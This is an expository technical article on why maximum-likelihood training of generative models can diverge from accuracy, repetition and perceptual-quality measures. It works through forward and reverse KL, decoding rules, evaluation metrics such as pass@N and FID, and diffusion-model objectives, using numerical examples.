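# Why maximum-likelihood training can produce generative models that score poorly on accuracy, repetition and perceptual quality

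## What likelihood training optimises and what generated output is judged by

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or video resembling a set of recorded examples. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over possible outputs, and its parameters, often billions of numbers, determine the probability of each output. Maximum-likelihood training chooses the parameters that make the recorded data as probable as possible. Nearly all language models are first trained this way, and many image and video models are trained with a closely related objective. Users judge the output by other standards, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a passage has begun to repeat itself, or whether a video frame looks sharp. Training can meet its objective and still produce a model that scores poorly on these standards. The cause may be the objective, but it may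 also be a shortage of data, a model too restrictive to fit the data, the procedure that picks an output, or the score itself.

### Likelihood, cross-entropy and squared error

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. It gives a probability to a whole sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

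$$q_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This factorisation is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact for every distribution over sequences. If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the sequence has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, so the negative log-probability of the sequence is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 2.41.

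Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that a model *q* gives to data from a distribution *p*. Adding and subtracting log *p* splits it into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p,\,q)}$$

Training cannot change the entropy, which depends only on the data. It can only reduce the remaining term, the forward KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence is large when the model gives little probability to outcomes that have substantial probability in the data. Suppose that after some phrase writers continue with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, while a model gives each word a probability of one half. The cross-entropy is 0.693 (in natural-log units), of which 0.611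 is entropy and 0.082 is divergence. A perfect model would still have a loss of 0.611. For real text nobody knows the entropy exactly, so one cannot tell from the loss alone how far the model is from the data. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token and carries the same information.

The *p* in the formula is ambiguous. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, distinguishes three distributions that much of the literature writes with a single letter: the unknown law that produces text, the empirical distribution of the training corpus, and the model. Training reduces the divergence from the corpus distribution to the model. A model that minimised it perfectly would copy the corpus and give probability zero to every sentence outside it. Practitioners want a small divergence from the unknown law, and they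 estimate progress towards it on held-out text. The network also generally cannot represent the unknown law exactly. The model is then misspecified, and even unlimited data and perfect optimisation would only produce the representable distribution with the smallest forward KL divergence from that law, which may be well above zero.

For pixels and other continuous quantities, engineers often train with squared error, and this too is maximum likelihood under an assumption. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard derivation. Let the network's prediction *f* be the mean of a Gaussian with fixed standard deviation σ. In *d* dimensions,

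$$-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\lVert y-f_\theta(x)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

$$\arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\lVert y-f_\theta(x)\rVert^2$$

because the last term of the first line does not contain θ. Least squares therefore fits, whether or not the engineer had this in mind, a distribution in which the possible outcomes form one round cloud around a single point. Where the real outcomes differ sharply from each other, the centre of that cloud is their average, which in a video frame looks blurred. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps, train on a weighted lower bound on the log-likelihood, with weights that depend on the noise level, as Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed for all the objectives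 in common use.

### Teacher forcing, and why likelihood is the usual choice

Every factor in the chain rule conditions on earlier tokens, which come from the data during training. If the model gives the recorded third word a low probability, the loss goes up, but the model still uses that recorded word to predict the fourth. Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced the term "teacher forcing" for this practice in 1989. During generation there is no recorded continuation, so each step conditions on the model's own earlier output, and errors can accumulate.

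Much of the objective's practical appeal also comes from teacher forcing. The full true sequence is available in advance, so a transformer, the network architecture behind current language models, can compute the loss at all positions in parallel. At each position, the loss corrects the network's raw scores by the difference between a vector with a one at the true token and the model's probabilities, so every token slightly changes the score of every entry in the vocabulary. A document of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 such corrections, whereas a pass-or-fail check on the finished document yields one bit. Gradient descent also cannot use this check directly, because a tiny change in the parameters almost never changes the most probable answer, and the accuracy of that answer therefore has a derivative of zero nearly everywhere.

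*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes likelihood as a surrogate that provides the differentiable, rich and stable signals needed to train large networks on massive data. A more principled defence is that, as Aboulalaâ notes, the logarithmic score is the only score, up to rescaling, that depends solely on the probability given to the event that occurred and that only the true distribution optimises in expectation. Likelihood is therefore a sound objective for anyone who wants the data distribution and has a model able to represent it. Problems arise when the user wants something else or the model cannot represent that distribution.

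### Decoding rules

A trained language model supplies a probability for every possible next token and leaves the choice open. A decoding rule makes the choice.

Plain sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. By the chain rule, the finished sequence is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole sequences. Plain sampling is the only one of the usual rules with this property. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one before drawing. With *T* = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and with *T* = 2 they become about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. A temperature of 1 gives plain sampling. Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus (or top-*p*) sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities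 add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95.

Greedy decoding, the limit of temperature zero, always takes the most probable next token, but this may not produce the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a sequence with probability 0.24, while the best sequence starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial sequences with every possible token at each step and keeping the most probable results. With a beam width of two, it finds the better sequence in this example. Both methods search for the mode, the single output to which the model gives the highest probability, but neither is certain to find it.

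### How evaluators score the output

Accuracy is the share of outputs that agree with a known answer, though how closely they must agree varies widely. In one task from Wu and colleagues, a model predicts how a web page will change after a click, and the prediction counts as correct only if it matches the actual change character for character.

For computer code, comparison with a reference solution works badly, because many different programs do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore ran generated programs against unit tests, short checks of a program's behaviour on known inputs. The tests act as a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects an output. The measure pass@N is the chance that at least one of N sampled outputs passes. To estimate it, one draws *M* samples for a problem, with *M* at least N, counts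 the number *c* that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}N = 1-\binom{M-c}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that N samples picked from the *M* all fail. With two passes in ten samples, pass@5 comes to 0.78. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − *c*/*M*)⁵ gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Their model Codex, a language model with further training on public code, solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature depended on N: for a smaller version of the model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied samples raise the chance that one of them works. So a single set of parameters has no single score on such a task until someone fixes the decoding rule and the number of attempts.

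Repetition rate, for text, is usually the share of an output's *n*-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) that duplicate an earlier one. "The cat sat the cat sat" contains five two-word runs, and two of them repeat earlier runs, so the rate is 40%. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, use runs of four and also count how often the next predicted token has already appeared in the recent context. The benchmark for that count is human text, and in the text they used, 49% of next tokens had appeared in the preceding 128 words. In Wu and colleagues' work on video, the rate seems to count whole predictions that are repetitive, because redrawing each prediction until it is non-repetitive brings the rate to zero.

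Four measures cover most of the work on images and video. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is squared error on a logarithmic scale,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\left(L^2/\mathrm{MSE}\right)$$

where *L* is the largest possible pixel value and MSE the mean squared error. Higher is better, and halving the error adds about 3 decibels. For a single image it ranks predictions exactly as squared error does, and it shares the defects of squared error. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out that such measures treat pixels as independent, and that blurring an image changes them little while changing its appearance a lot.

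The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images through their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ<sub>xy</sub>, which stand for brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by near-zero numbers. Identical images score 1.

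LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) replaces pixels with the internal activations of a neural network. The formula, which *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) writes out, adds up squared differences between the two images' normalised activations *F* over network layers *l* and positions *h*, *w*:

$$D(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(F^l_{hw}-F^l_{0,hw}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

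A lower LPIPS score is better. Zhang and colleagues fitted the channel weights *w<sub>l</sub>* to human choices about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original, part of a collection of 484,000 judgements. On those data, the network features beat PSNR and SSIM by large margins. The reason is less settled. According to the 2022 survey, features that are better at classification are also better at predicting perceived similarity, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that the two can be negatively correlated. LPIPS is a proxy for human perception, fitted to one kind of judgement on small patches.

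PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all need a true image to compare with. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced, compares two collections. One passes real and generated images through a classification network called Inception, computes the mean *m* and covariance *C* of the resulting features for each collection, and takes the distance between the two corresponding Gaussians:

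$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m-m_r\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C+C_r-2(CC_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript *r* marks the real images, and a lower FID is better. A generator that returned one flawless photograph a thousand times would score badly, because its features would have no spread. FID thus compares distributions, as likelihood does, but much more coarsely. Even so, Kingma and Gao note that the best FID scores for diffusion models came from objectives other than the plain likelihood bound.

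### When there would be no gap

Let *m* be the score of an output and *m*\* the level that users want. Write *p* for the data distribution, *q* for the model and *g* for the distribution of outputs that the decoding rule produces from the model. The shortfall then splits exactly, because the intermediate terms cancel:

$$m^*-\mathbb{E}_g[m]=\big(m^*-\mathbb{E}_p[m]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_p[m]-\mathbb{E}_q[m]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_q[m]-\mathbb{E}_g[m]\big)$$

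There is no gap if three conditions hold together: fresh draws from the data already score well (good data), the model matches the data distribution exactly (exact fit), and outputs are unmodified samples from the model (plain sampling). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a departure from one can offset a departure from another. For example, Aboulalaâ interprets top-*k* and nucleus sampling, which depart from plain sampling, as corrections for a poor fit among improbable tokens.

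Whether data are good enough for a perfect model of them to score well depends on the metric as much as on the data. If people answer a question correctly 70% of the time, a perfect model of those people does too. With squared error, the expected difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance, while the expected difference between a draw and the conditional mean (the average of all possible outcomes given the input) is only the variance. A perfect video model with plain sampling would therefore have double the expected squared error of a model that outputs the blurry average, or a PSNR about 3 decibels lower.

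Most of the ways a model can achieve high likelihood but produce poor output arise because it doesn't fit the data distribution exactly. A model with low cross-entropy can still give nonsense a small probability at every step, which is enough to spoil long samples. Because cross-entropy is averaged over all tokens, it can be low even when the model fits poorly at the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. When a model continues its own output, small errors in fit lead to contexts absent from the training data, where its predictions may be much worse. In long video rollouts, where each generated frame becomes input for the next, these errors enter again at every frame.

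Greedy decoding and beam search look for a highly probable output instead of sampling from the model, and the most probable output can be quite unlike a typical sample. Repetitive loops usually occur when one of these methods is used with a model that gives repeats too much probability. Squared-error training fits the data inexactly because it assumes a single Gaussian distribution, and the model then outputs the mean of that distribution instead of a sample. False statements can come from an inexact fit to rarely mentioned facts, or from mistakes by the people who wrote the corpus. Training on the metric itself deliberately gives up an exact fit to the data to raise the expected score directly.

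## How a model can have good likelihood and bad samples

When a model does not match the data distribution exactly, the training objective determines which errors are penalized most. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to outputs that occur in the data, but only lightly penalizes generating outputs that never occur. People who inspect samples tend to judge the other way round, because they notice junk at once but may never notice that something is missing.

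### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Suppose the data consist of two good outcomes, A and B, with probability 0.4995 each, and a junk outcome C, such as a corrupted web page, with probability 0.001. Someone has to choose between two imperfect models:

| | A | B | C (junk) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
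| Model 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The divergences are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. For model 1 they work out as follows:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q_1)=0.999\ln\frac{0.4995}{0.4}+0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.2}=0.222-0.005=0.217$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_1,p)=0.8\ln\frac{0.4}{0.4995}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.001}=-0.178+1.060=0.882$$

Forward KL weights each logarithm by the probability in the data. Junk has a weight of only 0.001, so model 1 can generate it two hundred times too often with almost no direct effect, and the divergence increases only because A and B lose probability. Reverse KL weights each logarithm by the model's own probability, so the junk term dominates. In model 2, outcome B contributes 1.95 nats to the forward divergence, because it makes up half the data but has a probability of only 0.01 under the model. It contributes slightly less than zero to the reverse divergence.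 Selecting by likelihood therefore favors model 1, which generates junk a fifth of the time, while selecting by reverse KL favors model 2, which almost never generates B.

If an otherwise perfect model moves a fraction ε of its probability to outputs that never occur in the data, its forward KL is −ln(1 − ε), however bad those outputs are. This is 0.22 nats when ε is a fifth and 0.69 when it is a half. If the model gives zero probability to anything that does occur, its forward KL is infinite. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on speeding up video generators, shows that when the data are a mixture of non-overlapping components with shares π<sub>j</sub>, a model that reproduces component *j* perfectly and nothing else has a reverse KL of −ln π<sub>j</sub>. A model that misses half of the data has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats, and one that misses only the rarest one per cent has 0.01.

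The textbook example fits a single Gaussian to data with two separate peaks. As *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) explains, minimising forward KL places the Gaussian at the overall mean with the total variance of the data, while minimising reverse KL places it on one of the peaks with roughly that peak's variance. For equal peaks at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the forward solution is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.04. Just over half of its samples fall more than 1.5 (three of the peaks' standard deviations) from both peaks, where only about 0.3% of the data lie. Its forward KL is still only 1.1 nats, compared with 35 for a Gaussian that matches one peak.

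These disagreements arise only because neither candidate matches the true distribution. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, points out that both divergences reach their minimum at the true distribution, so either would recover it with enough data and a flexible enough model. The likelihood objective's preference for models that generate junk over models that omit real data therefore appears only when the model is too restrictive or there is too little data.

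### Noise in ninety-nine samples out of a hundred

How little junk costs becomes clearer with long outputs. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, consider a model that draws from a good model with probability 0.01 and from a useless one, such as white noise, with probability 0.99. Its probability for any example is at least a hundredth of the good model's, and so

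$$-\ln\left[0.01\,q_{\text{good}}(x)+0.99\,q_{\text{noise}}(x)\right]\;\le\;-\ln q_{\text{good}}(x)+\ln 100$$

A mixture that samples from a good model 1% of the time and produces noise 99% of the time has a loss at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher per example than the good model. Suppose the good model has a loss of 2 nats per token on documents of 1,000 tokens. Its loss is then 2,000 nats per document, and the mixture's is at most 2,004.6. This raises the loss per token to at most 2.0046 and perplexity from 7.39 to at most 7.42. Researchers would regard the two models as practically equal, yet 99 out of 100 documents from the mixture are noise. The penalty is even easier to overlook with images. Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs.

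A prompt mostly fixes this problem, and language models are normally used with one. If the noise consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it gives each token of a real document a loss of 10.8 nats. After a single real token with a loss of 2 nats under the good component, the odds move from 99 to 1 in favour of noise to about 68 to 1 against it, and the mixture continues the text almost as well as the good model would. Nearly all of the extra 4.6 nats falls on that first token. Theis and colleagues note that a mixture for images would likewise do well at filling in missing pixels or at classification, where the input determines which component applies.

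However, the same limit on added loss also allows damage that no prompt can repair. If the model has a 0.0046 probability of replacing each token, independently, with a random one, the loss again rises by at most 4.6 nats per document, but only one document in a hundred contains no random token.

Conversely, a model can produce fine samples and have terrible likelihood. The extreme case is a lookup table of training images, the counterpart of a language model that copies its corpus. Theis and colleagues consider a variant that places a narrow Gaussian around each stored image, with noise too faint to see. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new image differs from its nearest stored neighbour by 0.1 per value, which would be a close match for natural photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the distance term alone lowers the log-likelihood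 by 3,072 × 0.1² / (2 × 0.01²), or about 154,000 nats. The model fails to generalise from limited data, and only held-out likelihood reveals this. Showing samples next to their nearest training images, a common check, can miss the failure, because in their experiment shifting an image by two pixels was enough to change which training image was closest.

Using the memoriser instead of the noise as the 99% component gives almost any model realistic samples and lowers its log-likelihood by at most 4.6 nats. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and visual appearance are largely independent in high dimensions. The constructions prove that one can be good while the other is bad, but they do not show that ordinary training leads to such models. Among models of one type, the two may well improve together. An earlier study they cite found that models with higher likelihood on small image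 patches also fooled human observers more often, though all of those models had the same training objective.

### Whether reverse KL describes judgement by eye

Huszár went further and argued that likelihood is the wrong objective for anyone who only wants realistic samples. He models a person who looks at one sample at a time and makes two assumptions. The perceived quality of a sample depends on its surprisal, the negative log-probability that the observer would give it, and the observer has learnt the true distribution *p* of natural stimuli. A generator *q* should then minimise the average surprisal of its own output:

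$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\log p(x)$$

This is cross-entropy with the two distributions exchanged. A generator could minimise it by repeating the most probable stimulus, so Huszár adds a term that rewards the entropy of *q*, and the sum is KL(*q*, *p*), the reverse KL. Models with a small reverse KL avoid anything that is unlikely in the data. Huszár wrote that likelihood-trained models "overgeneralise", and he attributed the strange sequences produced by recurrent networks of the time to this. He also criticised scheduled sampling, a remedy that mixes a model's own outputs into its training histories.

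The entropy term does not follow from the assumptions, since an observer who sees one sample at a time cannot tell whether the next will be different. Huszár adds it because he wants diversity, but it does little to encourage it. In the example above, a generator that produces only A has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats, close to the 0.64 of model 2. It would pass every test on single samples but disappoint someone who asked for a hundred pictures. *CoDMD* says that reverse KL never penalises modes that the model leaves out. This is slightly too strong, since −ln π is a penalty, but the penalty is small, and practically zero for rare kinds of output.

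The assumption about surprisal is also doubtful. Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has the same surprisal, 693 nats, but strict alternation of heads and tails doesn't look random. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) uses the alternating sequence to show that some formal definitions of realism are weak. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) argues that high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for realism and proposes a different measure from algorithmic information theory. Roughly, an output is suspicious if it has a much shorter description than its surprisal suggests. The alternating sequence fails this test because one line of code can print it. No program can compute the measure exactly, so in practice it serves as an ideal for critics to approximate.

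*Flow to the Mode* (2025), a paper on image compression, raised the probability of the random noise from which a decoder starts. As this probability rose, reconstructions kept getting closer to the originals in PSNR, but past a certain point their perceptual quality, measured with a variant of FID, got worse. The probability of the starting noise is only a rough stand-in for the probability of the finished image, so this evidence is only suggestive.

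Reverse KL has a practical defect as well, which Huszár acknowledges. Computing it requires the data probability of each generated sample, and the recorded data supply only examples. He therefore recommended a family of divergences that runs between the two directions:

$$\mathrm{JS}_\pi(p,q)=\pi\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p,\;\pi p+(1-\pi)q\big)+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q,\;\pi p+(1-\pi)q\big)$$

Near π = 0 it behaves like forward KL, near π = 1 it behaves like reverse KL, and at π = ½ it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a classifier trained to distinguish its output from real data, approximately minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Huszár took this as an explanation for their sharp images. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not always rank models the way reverse KL does. It is 0.07 for model 1 above and 0.19 for model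 2, so it ranks model 1, the one with the junk, as better.

The choice of divergence can be tested directly when a fast "student" is trained to generate in one step what a slow diffusion model, the "teacher", generates in many. The teacher takes the place of the data and can supply the gradient of its log-density at any sample. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (Xu, Nie and Vahdat, 2025) shows that, for a whole class of divergences, the training signal is the difference between the teacher's and student's log-density gradients, multiplied by a weight that depends on *r*, the ratio of teacher to student density. The weight is 1 for reverse KL, *r* for forward KL and *r*/(*r* + 1) for Jensen–Shannon. Forward KL therefore gives the most weight to samples that the student produces too rarely, which improves coverage but makes the training signal noisy. Reverse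 KL was the standard choice, but Xu and colleagues obtained better image scores with divergences that are less mode-seeking. Divergences with wide coverage did best on CIFAR-10, and those with less noisy gradients did best on larger datasets. The main score, FID, also rewards variety, so the result is evidence against reverse KL as a general objective for image generators, but weaker evidence about how a person would judge individual samples.

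### Likelihood and image quality in diffusion models

Image models provide cleaner evidence that likelihood and sample quality can part, because researchers have trained the same network on two versions of the objective. The best-known comparison is in Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that made diffusion models competitive. Their procedure adds Gaussian noise to an image in 1,000 small steps and trains a network ε<sub>θ</sub> to predict the noise ε in the result. The bound on the negative log-likelihood is a sum over steps *t* of terms of the form

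$$\frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

where β<sub>t</sub> is the variance of the noise added at step *t*, α<sub>t</sub> = 1 − β<sub>t</sub>, ᾱ<sub>t</sub> is the product of the α's up to *t*, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is the variance that the model uses when it reverses the step. The alternative objective sets the fraction to 1 at every step. With their noise schedule and σ<sub>t</sub>² = β<sub>t</sub>, the bound weights an error at step 2, where the image is nearly clean, about 27 times as heavily as an error at step 1,000, where only noise remains. The simplified objective moves the network's effort from faint noise to heavy noise.

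| CIFAR-10 model | Bits per dimension (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, likelihood bound | at most 3.70 | 13.51 |
| Ho and colleagues, simplified objective | at most 3.75 | 3.17 |
| VDM, trained for likelihood | 2.64 | 9.37 |
| EDM, trained for image quality | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| EDM at high noise, VDM at low noise | 2.63 | 2.01 |

Bits per dimension is the negative log-likelihood in base 2, divided by the number of values in an image (3,072). Training on the bound improved the likelihood, as expected, but made the FID four times as high.

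Ho and colleagues also measured how many bits their best model uses for visible and invisible detail. Its 3.75 bits per dimension can be read as the length of a code that stores the image without loss. Of those bits, 1.78 describe the image up to an average error of 0.95 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, and the remaining 1.97 describe that error. More than half of the code therefore describes detail that nobody can see. Likelihood counts every bit equally, and a network of limited size that uses capacity to save bits on invisible detail has less left for shapes and objects. This mechanism is different from spreading probability over junk.

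Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this account in *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, which is the source of the last three rows of the table. They joined two existing models. EDM, a model built for image quality, starts generation from pure noise, and VDM, a model trained on the likelihood bound, takes over for the last 30% of the noise range. The combination has the same FID as EDM and the same likelihood as VDM, which is better than EDM's by 0.58 bits per dimension, or nearly 1,800 bits per image. When VDM took over much earlier, at the highest noise level it had been trained on, FID rose to 7.73. On ImageNet32, a larger set of equally small images, the combination matched VDM's likelihood of 3.72 bits per dimension and had a better FID (6.58) than either EDM (7.38) or VDM (9.85).

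Good likelihood and good sample quality are therefore compatible. They compete when a single network has to serve both, but the combination uses two full networks. An earlier paper, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), also supports this, reporting that both improved smoothly with model size and computation. The evidence from Esfandiari and colleagues is limited to images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they had to find the best switching point by trial.

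Can a network of fixed size get better samples by leaving likelihood behind? Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, took diffusion models that had finished their normal training and continued with a loss borrowed from GANs. They freeze a copy of the model, let it generate images, and train the other copy to tell these from real ones, using as classifier

$$d_\theta(x)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\log\frac{q_\theta(x)}{q_{\text{frozen}}(x)}\right)$$

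Zheng and colleagues trained existing models further with a loss that a model can reduce only by raising its probability for real images and lowering it for its own earlier output. Likelihood training lacks the second effect because it never evaluates the model's samples. FID improved from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.96 to 1.26 on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, and each round took less than 1% of the original training. In theory, the basic form of this loss has the same optimum as likelihood, the data distribution. Improvement without any change to the network is therefore consistent with the view that likelihood training had spread limited capacity too widely. But the version they used has two adjustable constants, which they tuned for the best results, and some values of these constants move the optimum beyond the data distribution towards its densest regions.

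All of these comparisons use FID, and researchers disagree about how much it captures. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) describes it as a balanced measure of fidelity and diversity that correlates well with human perception. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that a model can have a low FID and still omit whole kinds of image. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed two separate numbers, one for how realistic the samples are and one for how much of the data they cover. It found support for the common belief that variational autoencoders, which train on a likelihood bound, give poorer samples than GANs but leave out less of the data. One would expect this pattern from the asymmetry of KL.

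### Total variation as an alternative for text

Text generators might benefit from an objective that tolerates some omission without going as far as reverse KL. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, start from the distance

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x\lvert p(x)-q(x)\rvert$$

which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. It treats junk and omissions alike. For the two models at the beginning of this section it is 0.20 and 0.49, so it sides with forward KL there. The difference lies in rare outcomes. Under likelihood, the gradient from a training example grows as one over the model's probability for it, so a single corrupted sentence that the model considers nearly impossible can cause a very large update. Total variation has no such explosion, because the penalty for missing an outcome completely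 cannot exceed the outcome's own probability.

Total variation also requires the unknown data probabilities, so Ji and colleagues derive a substitute called TaiLr. It multiplies the usual loss for each true token, −log *q*, by the weight

$$\frac{q}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,q}$$

and treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. With γ = 0 this is ordinary likelihood training. With γ = 0.1, a token to which the model gives probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.91, and a token with probability 0.0001 has a weight of 0.001. The gradient is the same, up to a constant factor, as that of −log(γ + (1 − γ)*q*), so the method amounts to likelihood with a floor inside the logarithm. Missing a token altogether then costs a finite amount instead of an infinite one.

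The floor has a price, since the data distribution is no longer the optimum. For the data with outcomes A, B and C and γ = 0.1, a fully flexible model would give A and B one half each and C nothing, which is just what one wants if C is junk. If writers choose "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, it would settle at 74% and 26%, and with γ = 1 it would always write "tea". The objective cannot distinguish a corrupted token from a rare but correct one. (In practice Ji and colleagues set a lower limit on the weight, which softens the effect.)

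*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* first tests its method, TaiLr, on data from a known source, a small recurrent network fitted to image captions. Two networks of the same design learn from 10,000 of the source's sentences, one by maximum likelihood and one with TaiLr. Sample quality was measured by the source's perplexity on each network's samples, where lower is better, and it was 31.6 after likelihood training and 26.9 with TaiLr. The likelihood-trained network thus produced worse samples even though perplexity on held-out sentences was about equal, at 22.6 and 22.4. Because both networks could in principle have copied the source exactly, the bad samples came from having too few examples and not from a restrictive model.

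TaiLr's gains on real tasks were modest. German-to-English translation went from 34.3 to 35.1 on BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. For stories written from a title, Mauve, which measures how close the distribution of generated text is to that of human text, went from 56 to 65. GOLD, a reinforcement-learning method that concentrates on a few modes of the data, clearly lost variety on the story task. Only 47% of its four-word runs were distinct, against 84% after likelihood training, and its Mauve score was 15. The best γ for TaiLr was about 0.1 in translation. For stories, where many continuations are acceptable, it was about 0.00001, which is very close to ordinary likelihood training. Other values did markedly worse.

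## Why lower cross-entropy need not mean more correct answers

Take two models that answer questions with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A hedging model gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 every time and the wrong answer 0.51. Its loss is −ln 0.49, or 0.71 nats per question, and with greedy decoding it gets every question wrong. A confident model gives the right answer 0.9 on 60% of the questions and 0.05 on the other 40%. Greedy decoding then gets 60% right, but the loss is higher:

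$$0.6\,(-\ln 0.9)+0.4\,(-\ln 0.05)=0.06+1.20=1.26$$

Selecting by cross-entropy means choosing the model that is always wrong. The confident model also does better under plain sampling, though only by 56% to 49%.

Greedy accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest probability, while the loss depends on how much probability the right answer gets. The confident model's wrong answers account for 95% of its loss because it gives each of them a probability of 0.95. If it gave its preferred answer 0.6 every time, greedy decoding would produce the same answers, but the loss would fall to 0.67, below that of the hedging model. The confident model's high loss therefore comes from poor calibration, a mismatch between its probabilities and how often its answers are correct, which greedy accuracy does not measure.

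A low enough cross-entropy does limit the error rate. Greedy decoding can miss the right answer only if the model gives that answer a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on that question. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. With a loss of 0.1, at most about 14% of the answers are wrong. With the hedging model's loss of 0.71, the bound is above 100% and so rules nothing out. The bound applies only to a loss computed on the answers alone, because the loss on ordinary text also includes the entropy of all the words that have no single right continuation.

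### Wording and substance

In a worked math solution, a few tokens determine whether the result is right, and most of the others affect only the wording. Suppose a solution contains 100 places where writers choose evenly between two synonyms, and a model picks one of them 90% of the time. The forward KL divergence is 0.51 nats at each place and 51 nats for the whole solution, yet the model makes no mistakes. Another model reproduces the choice of synonyms perfectly but writes a wrong digit half the time at one place. Its divergence is 0.69 nats, and half of its answers are wrong.

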